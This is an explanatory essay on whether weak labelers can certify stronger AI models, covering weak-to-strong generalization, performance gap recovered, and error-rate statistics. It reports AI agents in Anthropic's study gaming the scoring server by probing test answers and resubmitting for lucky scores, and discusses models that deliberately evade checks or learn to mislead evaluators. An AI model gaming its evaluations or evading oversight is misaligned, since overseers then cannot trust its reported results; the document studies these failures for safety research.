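# Can weak labels certify a stronger model? The evidence from weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

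## What would it mean for weak labels to certify a strong model?

Developers check an AI system by having a person or another model label its outputs, such as answers or pieces of code, as acceptable or unacceptable. They use the labels to train the system, to decide whether to release it, or both. This depends on the labeler being able to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Once a system becomes more capable than its labelers, some labels will be wrong, and no one available can identify which ones.

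*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. To study this problem with existing models, the researchers replaced the human reviewers with a small language model and trained a much larger model on its labels. The larger model usually became more accurate than the small one. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough, but that depends on what claim they are used to support. The most important claim for safety is that the stronger model's unacceptable outputs are rare.

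A labeler can be weak for lack of time as well as lack of skill. An expert with three minutes per answer may let through many of the errors that a novice would. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human checkers long before its difficulty does. It quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

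The *weak labeler* is the less capable (or more hurried) person or model whose verdicts, some of them wrong, serve as *weak labels*. The *strong student* is a more capable model that learns from these labels. *Ground truth* means the correct labels, which experimenters have but developers would lack in the situation the experiments simulate. An *unacceptable output* breaks the standard in question, whether or not the labeler notices.

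### The parts of a certificate

Here, to *certify* a model is to support a claim that gives a bound on how often unacceptable outputs occur, a level of confidence in that bound, and the conditions it covers. For example, a certificate might state that when a model answers customers' questions about their bank accounts, fewer than 1% of its answers are unacceptable, at 95% confidence. A certificate can also give a minimum failure rate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such claims, and shows with 95% confidence that a small open model, Qwen-3 (4B), has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a stated distribution of adversarial prompts.

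To bound the failure rate, an evaluator draws prompts at random from the stated conditions, runs the model on each and counts the failures. If 299 outputs contain no failures, they support a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, because a model that failed at least 1% of the time would produce 299 outputs without a failure less than 5% of the time ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$). Even with a perfect labeler, a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 outputs without a failure.

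For the confidence level, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test that starts by assuming the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level. The tester certifies the model only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, and sets in advance the highest acceptable probability of certifying a model that should not pass. Failing to certify a good model is also an error, but it makes the test less useful without undermining the guarantee.

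The conditions are the part that people most easily forget. They can be as narrow as one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single given prompt. More often the conditions are a distribution of prompts, and a result for one distribution can fail badly on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a rule that accepts a model's answer only if the model's stated confidence clears a threshold. The paper sets thresholds on ARC, a set of school science questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 20% among accepted answers, and then applies them to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. One of the five models exceeded the limit by only 1.3 percentage points, but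 two others exceeded it by about 30, so roughly half of their accepted answers were wrong.

This arithmetic assumes that all 299 verdicts are correct. If a weak labeler accepts every output, the model may not have failed, or it may have failed in a way that the labeler systematically passes (a *blind spot*). Labeling ten times as many outputs cannot distinguish the two cases, because it shrinks the sampling error but does not remove the blind spot.

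### What the labels are for

Weak labels can enter a safety claim by different routes, and their errors do different damage on each.

One route is to train the strong student on weak labels to sort acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, then use it as a filter between another model and its users. Burns and colleagues hope that their methods could eventually produce superhuman safety classifiers that can tell, for instance, whether a piece of code hides a backdoor. The certificate would then apply to the outputs that get through the filter, so the student has to flag outputs that its teacher would have passed.

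Developers can also use the labels to train the generator, the model that produces the outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers collect human evaluations of a set of outputs, train a *reward model* to imitate those evaluations, and optimize the generator for a high score from the reward model. A wrong label does more harm in training than in a filter, because if labelers tend to approve a certain type of wrong answer, training pushes the generator to produce more of it.

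Finally, a labeler can judge a sample of finished outputs without any model being trained on the verdicts. The share it flags is evidence about the failure rate, and a smaller set of expert labels can help correct that share for the labeler's known error rates. The correction works only for the kinds of error that the experts saw in their sample.

In practice, a developer may well use the same labelers, or a reward model trained on their judgments, both to train the generator and to audit it before release. That audit is unlikely to find the faults that training introduced, because the labelers will probably miss the same errors again.

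### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Two measures from medical testing describe how well a labeler does. *Sensitivity* is the share of unacceptable outputs the labeler flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs it lets pass. There is usually a trade-off between the two. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that for medical tests, one increases as the other decreases.

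Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are unacceptable, a *base rate* of 1%. A labeler with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 70 of the 100 and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs. It therefore judges 8,980 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 89.8%. A labeler that passes every output would judge 9,900 correctly, an accuracy of 99%.

Accuracy ranks the useless labeler higher because unacceptable outputs are so few that missing every one of them hardly shows. This is easy to overlook in experiments, which often use a very different base rate. Burns and colleagues, for example, turned 22 language benchmarks into two-way classification tasks with roughly equal numbers in each class. On a set that is half unacceptable, accuracy is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity, and very different labelers can tie:

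| Labeler | Accuracy if half the outputs are unacceptable | Missed, of 100 unacceptable | False alarms, of 9,900 acceptable | Accuracy if 1% are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 80% | 30 | 990 | 89.8% |
| 60% sensitivity, 100% specificity | 80% | 40 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 100% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 80% | 0 | 3,960 | 60.4% |
| Passes everything | 50% | 100 | 0 | 99% |

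Three of these labelers score 80% on the balanced set. When 1% of outputs are unacceptable, the most accurate of the three also misses the most unacceptable outputs.

How often a flag is correct also depends on the base rate. Of the 1,060 outputs that the first labeler flags, only 70, or 6.6%, are unacceptable. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for makers of medical tests, gives a similar example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A positive result is right 82% of the time when half the people tested have the condition, but only 19% of the time when 5% have it. Filtering out the flagged outputs still cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.34%, because only 30 of the 8,940 outputs that the labeler passes are unacceptable. That would satisfy a bound of 0.5% but not one of 0.1%.

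Textbooks treat a test's sensitivity and specificity as unaffected by the base rate. According to the guide, this requires similar settings and populations, a condition that is hard to meet with AI outputs. A labeler's sensitivity is an average over the mix of faults it happened to face. If two thirds of the unacceptable outputs were crude and the labeler caught 95% of those, while one third were subtle and it caught 20%, its sensitivity would be 70%. If a newer model made no crude errors, the same labeler's sensitivity would drop to 20%, even though the labeler is no worse and the base rate may even have fallen.

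Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That figure measures the reviewer's sensitivity to faults that the company's own engineers had let through, but the analysis could only count bugs that had already caused an incident. A certificate has to cover the bugs that no one has noticed, and there is no ground truth for those.

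### Where unacceptable outputs come from

Whether a measured sensitivity carries over to new outputs depends on why those outputs are unacceptable. Some are *honest errors*, which a model makes because it lacks ability or information and without regard to who is checking. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to cope well with mistakes of this kind. Other errors are ones that training favors because the labeler approves them. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge each answer to questions about a long passage. Before RLHF, in one of their setups, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers; afterwards they accepted 65.1%, although the model had hardly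 become more accurate. No one had set out to make it misleading. Then there is *deliberate evasion*, where the producer of an unacceptable output expects the check to miss it. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that gives confident answers which stand up to human scrutiny and which it knows to be incorrect. (They file this under "misalignment", a broader term that also takes in biases a model has picked up in training with no intent to hide anything.)

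Honest errors may often fall in the labeler's blind spots, since problems that are hard for the model tend to be hard for its checkers, but they are not selected for escaping detection. One can therefore estimate the labeler's sensitivity on a representative sample of honest errors and expect the estimate to hold for similar errors. It may not hold after training against the labeler, because such training shifts the outputs toward the region where the labeler is unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) documents this shift with a model as evaluator. Late in a long training run, the reward was still rising while accuracy dropped sharply. Deliberate evasion makes estimation even harder, since a model that can tell a test from real use might produce nothing unacceptable in the sample.

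The first question is whether a strong model trained on weak labels is better than its labeler at spotting unacceptable outputs, particularly those the labeler passes. A gain in accuracy is not enough to show this. Suppose a student of the labeler with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity learns to avoid all 990 false alarms and nothing else. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 85%, up from the labeler's 80%, but it misses the same 30 unacceptable outputs. The second question is whether a student that does better at spotting unacceptable outputs would still catch them once training or a model's own aims had shaped them to get past the check. Burns and colleagues left that open in 2023, listing robustness to optimization pressure among the problems for future work. Their plan for using the method assumed that the pretrained models it starts from would not be deceptive.

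## What does "performance gap recovered" measure, and what has been found?

Experimenters need a task with known correct answers to test whether a student model outperforms its labeler. Burns and colleagues used such tasks in their December 2023 study, and much of the later work copies their design.

### Three training runs and a ratio

In the first run, Burns and colleagues took a small language model that had already learned general skills from a large body of text (its *pretraining*) and trained it further on correct labels for one task, a step called *fine-tuning*. The small model then labeled examples it had not seen, producing the weak labels. In the second run, they fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those weak labels to produce the strong student. In the third, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels. That copy's performance is the *strong ceiling*,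 which represents what the large model can do on the task without errors in its training labels.

*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from labeler to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student that copied its labeler, including its mistakes, would score 0. One that matched the ceiling would score 1, and one that did worse than its labeler would score below 0.

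An image experiment by Burns and colleagues illustrates the calculation. They ran it because their language models had probably seen questions like the test questions during pretraining, which could make the knowledge artificially easy to bring out. The labeler was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The student was a much stronger vision model from the DINO family, which had learned from images alone, without category labels. They trained a simple classifier on the DINO model's internal representations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. The student reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained with correct labels.

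$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%$$

The student recovered about two fifths of the gap between its weak supervisor and the ceiling model. It was still wrong on 35.8% of the photographs. Even with a PGR of 100%, it would only have matched the ceiling model, which was wrong on a quarter of them. PGR measures the student's accuracy relative to the other two models, so it doesn't show how often any of the three is wrong.

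This matters when comparing results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) report both accuracy and PGR for Qwen-14B, a student with 14 billion parameters, under two different labelers. The table shows some of their plain fine-tuning results on SciQ (science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) alongside the image results.

| Task and models | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Student's error rate |
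|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet and smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 39.3% |
| Images, AlexNet and larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% | 35.8% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 and Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46.0% | 22.1% |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 44.8% | 11.9% |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 and Qwen-14B | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 3.9% | 34.1% |

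The smaller DINO model has a higher PGR but lower accuracy than the larger one. On SciQ, two students with nearly the same PGR have error rates that differ almost twofold. Estimating how many bad outputs a student would let through requires its accuracy and, beyond that, its sensitivity and specificity, which papers on PGR seldom report.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. They tried plain fine-tuning on weak labels in three settings and found that students beat their labelers almost everywhere, though by widely varying margins.

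The 22 language tasks, which range from ethical judgments to sentiment in tweets, gave the best results. PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak labelers and far larger students. It rose with the size of both the labeler and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because the worry is about a widening gap between labeler and student.

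The pattern was reversed in chess puzzles, where the models saw the moves leading to a position and had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest labelers and could exceed 40% when the labeler was not much smaller than the student. For any given labeler, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tested the large models without fine-tuning and found that some students of very weak labelers had become worse at the puzzles than they were before training. PGR measures the student's progress from the labeler's level, so it cannot show whether training made the student worse.

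The third setting, reward modeling, is the closest to checking a model's outputs. Given a conversation with ChatGPT and two possible replies, the student had to predict which reply people had preferred. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when labeler and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF would scale poorly to models more capable than their human evaluators. The ground truth in this setting is a record of human preferences, so a "correct" prediction is one that matches what people preferred, even when they wrongly liked a reply. A student with a PGR of 100% would match those preferences as often as the ceiling does.

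The basic effect also appears in models other than OpenAI's. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the labeler and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. Instead of accuracy, it measured how reliably a model ranks a positive example above a negative one. On four of the 25 datasets, the labeler, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its labeler on the other 21.

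### Training the student to disagree

Plain fine-tuning trains the student to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones, so with enough data and training it should end up copying its labeler. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the student was much larger than the labeler. The student's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

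Their main remedy was an *auxiliary confidence loss*. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and this one adds a second term to the usual penalty for departing from the weak label:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability for the answer "yes" on example $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the labeler's. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a predicted probability moves away from its target. The new element is $\hat f_t(x)$, the student's current prediction, rounded up to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and down to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this rounded prediction counts. It rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

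The two terms are equivalent to one penalty with the blended target $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold, so $\hat f_t(x) = 1$. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down toward 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student can keep its answer, and the probability it gives "yes" rises slightly. When the labeler and student agree, the extra term mainly makes the student more confident.

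With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance, comes from this wide gap between labeler and student. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. EleutherAI, working with much smaller models than GPT-4, found the loss better on 16 of 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence that it helps on a typical dataset (p = 0.135).

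The blended target does not distinguish the student's correct disagreements with the labeler from its mistakes, so the method depends on the student being right when the two disagree. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the labeler, Lang and colleagues found that the confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy to 62.2%, below the labeler's 64.9%, for a PGR of −10.8%. With Qwen-1.8B, a better labeler, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 17.6% to 32.9%.

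The threshold $t$ poses another problem for certification. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as "yes", which suited their balanced classes. If only 1% of outputs are unacceptable, this threshold would teach the student to reject many good ones. For unequal classes, they suggest estimating the proportion from the labeler's predictions. But the earlier labeler with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 10.6% of outputs when only 1% are unacceptable, and a labeler that misses a whole class of faults would set the proportion too low for that class. Choosing the threshold well requires already knowing the failure rate, which the certificate is meant to establish. In early experiments with related confidence losses, Burns and colleagues got negative results on highly unbalanced data.

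They also tried two other methods. *Bootstrapping* replaces one large jump with several small ones. The labeler teaches a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on. This helped clearly in chess, where small gaps had always given better results, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. *Generative fine-tuning* first trains the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without information about which reply people preferred, so that the relevant concepts become more prominent in the model. It added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR in reward modeling. None of the methods worked in all three settings.

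### Claude agents search for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the study. The labeler was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was again to tell which of two chat replies is better. The test set combined examples from the same sources as the training data with examples from two other benchmarks.

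Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own computing environment and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and all nine shared findings and code. The agents had no access to the correct labels of the training or test data, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR. Within five days, or 800 hours of agent time, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

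The researchers published five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It is especially relevant here because it is meant to estimate the labeler's error rates without any correct labels.

The agent's program first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two replies, A or B. It repeats this with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model favors one reply each time. The average serves as a *prior*, a starting probability that A is better. The spread across wordings shows how stable the model's preference is.

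Next, the program models the labeler as a noisy channel. For each example, it estimates the probability that the labeler would choose A if A were better, and the probability that it would choose A if B were better. These correspond to sensitivity and one minus specificity, except that they vary with the labeler's confidence, how firm and stable the strong model's prediction is, and whether the two agree. Because there is no ground truth to count errors against, the program picks the probabilities that make the observed weak labels most likely, given the strong model's predictions.

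Bayes' rule then combines the two. Say the prior that A is better is 0.9, but the labeler says B. In cases like this one, the program estimates that the labeler says B 40% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is. The probability that A is better becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.82$$

So the student trains on a target of 82% for A, although its labeler said B. The program softens the uncertain targets and fine-tunes the student. It then uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate the labeler's error rates and recomputes the targets. The method runs this cycle twice.

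Errors that the labeler and student share are the worst kind for certification, because the procedure cannot detect them. Its only evidence that an answer is right is that the two models agree. If B is really better, but the strong model again starts at 0.9 for A and the labeler also says A, then under the same error rates the target for A rises to 0.96.

### How well the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether math solutions are correct and whether code is correct. They could retune settings but not change the methods. The top method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where its score was still about double that of the best human-tuned method. The second scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its labeler on code. They attribute that failure to the method's reliance on what the strong model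 can do before any training, since this model was much worse at judging code than math.

The researchers also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with data about which replies people find helpful. It gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' "most effective" method, but the technical account identifies it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 has no reported production test. The researchers think EM Posterior didn't clearly help because the base model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to use for correcting labels. They had asked the model only for a one-letter answer and suspect that its preferences would have been stronger if it had reasoned first. They could diagnose the problem because they had a trustworthy evaluation that showed no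 clear gain.

### Shortcuts and lucky seeds

The agents also found ways to raise their score that have nothing to do with learning from a weak labeler. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem is usually right, and had the student choose it. On the code task, the agents worked out which language model had written each solution and which models' solutions were more often correct. Some wrote tests and ran the code.

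Others exploited the scoring server. An agent can change only one prediction and resubmit; if PGR rises, the new answer is correct. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure of. They also trained the same method with many random seeds (the numbers that set the random parts of training), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

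The shortcuts in the data deserve more attention than the cheating. On math and code, methods that exploited them also scored well on the researchers' out-of-distribution test sets, which contained harder problems or problems from another source. A high PGR therefore does not prove that the student learned anything from the labeler or used its own knowledge. A rule such as "the most common answer is correct" also fails on problems where most solvers make the same mistake, so a checker that had learned the rule would accept errors that many models share.

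### Choosing a method by its score

Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to train their labeler and their ceiling model, and to calculate PGR. Researchers in such experiments also use correct labels to choose which method, settings and training checkpoint to report. A real certifier could not make those choices in the same way, because nobody could reliably grade the outputs.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge checking their methods against ground truth many times while developing them. As a safeguard, they tuned settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. On the language tasks, they used only weak labels to decide when to stop training. They also tested stopping each run at its best point according to ground truth, which they call "cheating", and this gave about 10 percentage points more PGR than stopping according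 to weak labels. For students much larger than their labelers, the difference was about 15 points with plain fine-tuning and only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Older research suggests that the effect can be much larger. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five methods for learning from cheap, error-prone labels, such as those that keyword rules produce. Each method started from the same pretrained model and was run on eight language datasets. When the researchers used correctly labeled examples to choose the settings and the stopping point, every method beat the weak labels on average. When they used weakly labeled examples instead, the gains almost disappeared, and the chosen models did no better than models with randomly picked settings. Several years of apparent progress had therefore depended on a small number of correct labels that the methods were not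 supposed to need.

That finding does not fully carry over to EleutherAI's experiments, which also used weak labels to decide when to stop training. The students still beat the labeler on every dataset where there was room to do so. Some improvement over the labeler seems to be real and to need no correct labels for selection, at least with large pretrained students on ordinary language tasks. The size of the measured improvement may still depend on correct labels, particularly when it is the best score from a long search. The agents in Anthropic's study had unlimited access to the test score, and Wen and colleagues concede that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods.

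Chance alone can then produce high scores. If 150 methods all have a true PGR of 0.50, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best measured score will be about 0.63 on average. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They warn that the top score among roughly 150 scored methods is biased upward for this reason. They also flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model."

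Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using a different test at each stage. The agents optimized one set of benchmarks, the researchers picked the winner using another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the final test was an automated audit that had not been used in either step. Unlike PGR, their measure runs from the model's own score before training to a perfect score, so it would reveal both a student damaged by training and a low ceiling. It still requires benchmarks that grade the behavior correctly, and Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

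### What a PGR of 0.97 supports

The PGR of 0.97 shows that, for that pair of models and that kind of data, a student trained without correct labels came very close to one trained with them. In 2023, the same kind of task had given a PGR of about 0.1. The agents did not need to supply new knowledge. Other methods could bring out most of what correct labels would have brought out of the strong model, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong research.

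A developer who wants to certify a new system, by contrast, has to pick a method in advance, on tasks where ground truth exists, and then trust it on a task where there is none. The transfer tests are the closest evidence for how well this would work. Their results were 0.94, 0.75, 0.47, one value below zero, and one gain too small to distinguish from noise. Even these results may overstate how well the methods transfer, because the researchers retuned the settings for math and code. Without ground truth, the developer also couldn't tell which of the five outcomes had occurred. EleutherAI concluded from its own uneven results that someone has to verify that a student has generalized well, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

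Even if the developer knew that PGR was 0.97, the failure rate could still be high. On SciQ, with GPT-2 as the labeler, a student with that PGR would be wrong 7.5% of the time. The ceiling model is itself wrong 6.6% of the time, so even perfect recovery would not bring the student within a 1% error bound.

Like accuracy, PGR doesn't show which errors remain. Two students with the same near-perfect PGR can differ by a factor of two in how many unacceptable outputs they miss, which is the kind of error a safety certificate is about. The earlier labeler, with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, scores 80% on a balanced set. If the ceiling has 95% sensitivity and specificity, a student with a PGR of 0.97 scores 94.55%. That student might have 94.55% sensitivity and specificity, and so miss 5.45 of every 100 unacceptable outputs, close to the ceiling's 5. Or it might pass every acceptable output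 but miss 10.9 of every 100 unacceptable ones.

Expert labels can help with the selection problem, but many are needed when unacceptable outputs are rare. Zhu and colleagues found that a handful of correctly labeled examples per class was often enough for choosing settings, and that the benefit usually leveled off at around 30. On most of their datasets, training directly on these examples worked better than the elaborate methods once there were more than ten per class. If 1% of outputs are unacceptable, however, experts would have to check about 3,000 random outputs to find 30 unacceptable ones. The developer could then estimate the failure rate directly from those 3,000 expert verdicts, without the weak labels.

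## Why can a student do better than the labels it was trained on?

Training pushes a student to match all its weak labels, including the wrong ones. Whether the student becomes more accurate than the labels depends on what kind of mistakes the labeler makes and whether the student can learn to predict them.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Take a labeler that is right about 80% of outputs, and suppose its mistakes are random: every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the output. A student that applied the true rule would disagree with 20% of the labels. A student that departs from the true rule on a share $d$ of outputs disagrees with 20% of the labels where it follows the rule and with 80% where it departs from it. In total, it disagrees with

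$$0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8\,d = 0.2 + 0.6\,d$$

of the labels. This is smallest when $d = 0$, so the student that fits the labels best has learned the true rule and makes no mistakes, although a fifth of its labels were wrong. For a general error rate $\rho$ the total is $\rho + (1-2\rho)\,d$, and the same conclusion holds for any rate below one half. The student needs enough examples for the errors to average out, and it must not simply memorize the label of each example.

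Now suppose the labeler approves every program longer than 500 lines and judges shorter ones correctly. If long, faulty programs make up a fifth of all outputs, the labeler is again 80% accurate. The true rule still disagrees with 20% of the labels, but a rule that approves all long programs and judges short ones correctly matches every label. The student that fits the labels best learns that rule and is also 80% accurate. If it corrected half of the labeler's mistakes, it would disagree with 10% of the labels, so training penalizes every correction. More labels don't help, because they only make the pattern easier to learn.

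Even when label errors are random, a student can learn the right label for every kind of output it can tell apart only if the error rate is below one half for each kind. The labeler described earlier catches 95% of crude faults and 20% of subtle ones, so its sensitivity is 70% if there are two crude faults for every subtle one. Suppose its specificity is 90% and its errors are random within each kind of output. A student that gives each kind its most common label will then flag every crude fault, but no subtle faults or acceptable outputs. On a balanced set, the student's accuracy is 83%, compared with 80% for the labeler, but its sensitivity is 67%, compared with 70%. If the student reports probabilities, it will give subtle faults about a 20% chance of being unacceptable and acceptable outputs about 10%, so a lower threshold could still separate them, but choosing that threshold would require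 correct labels.

### How much do students copy?

Burns and colleagues recreated both kinds of error in a simplified setting. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized language model's internal representation of SciQ's science questions. The labeler could use only some of the features in this representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce every label. The student ended up little more accurate than its labeler. They then randomly flipped correct labels to make a second set that was as accurate as the first, and the student became much more accurate than those labels. Finally, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a labeler with 300 features. The student recovered to about that labeler's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the labeler's own pattern of errors.

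Language models that learn from smaller language models fall somewhere in between. One measure of copying is *agreement*, the share of test examples on which student and labeler give the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with an 80% accurate labeler exactly 80% of the time. In a two-class task, let $s$ be the share of the labeler's mistakes that the student copies, and $m$ the share of all examples on which the student is wrong and the labeler right. Then

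$$\text{agreement} = 0.8 - m + 0.2\,s, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - m - 0.2\,s.$$

Agreement above 80% is therefore a sign of copying. In all three of their settings, Burns and colleagues found consistently high agreement with plain fine-tuning, often noticeably above the labeler's accuracy.

A developer can measure how often the student agrees with the labeler without ground truth, but agreement alone doesn't show how accurate the student is. A student with 90% agreement could have corrected half of the labeler's mistakes and made none of its own ($s = 0.5$, $m = 0$), which gives 90% accuracy. It could also have copied every mistake and added others ($s = 1$, $m = 0.1$), which gives 70% accuracy.

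Larger students agreed less with their labelers than smaller students did, especially on examples the labeler got wrong. This was surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate, and the researchers had trained them to do so without stopping early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a handful of settings, the student's answers were correct more often than they agreed with the labeler's.

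To separate the effect of which labels are wrong from the effect of how many are wrong, the researchers built several sets of weak labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. They flipped correct labels at random, on the longest or shortest examples, or on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident or most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. This happened much sooner when the errors fell on the longest examples.

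In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the label as someone's opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046 from about 0.8, although the loss still produced a real gain on several tasks. The labels' accuracy and the student's knowledge stayed the same. The only change was that the student could now predict the labeler's mistakes as easily as its correct answers.

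### When correct neighbors outweigh wrong labels

A weak model's errors are neither random nor perfectly learnable, the two cases the 80% calculation covers. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a model always gives the same input the same label, so there is no randomness to average out. Their explanation is that a student may be unable to fit the wrong labels without also getting many correctly labeled examples wrong.

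Their main example is a crude labeler for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by ignoring all other words, and then it learns nothing more. Another student might use a representation in which paraphrases lie close together. Suppose a negative review contains "incredible" and gets the wrong label. Many of its paraphrases lack that word or contain "horrible". If the student treats paraphrases alike, fitting the wrong label would make it misclassify those paraphrases too.

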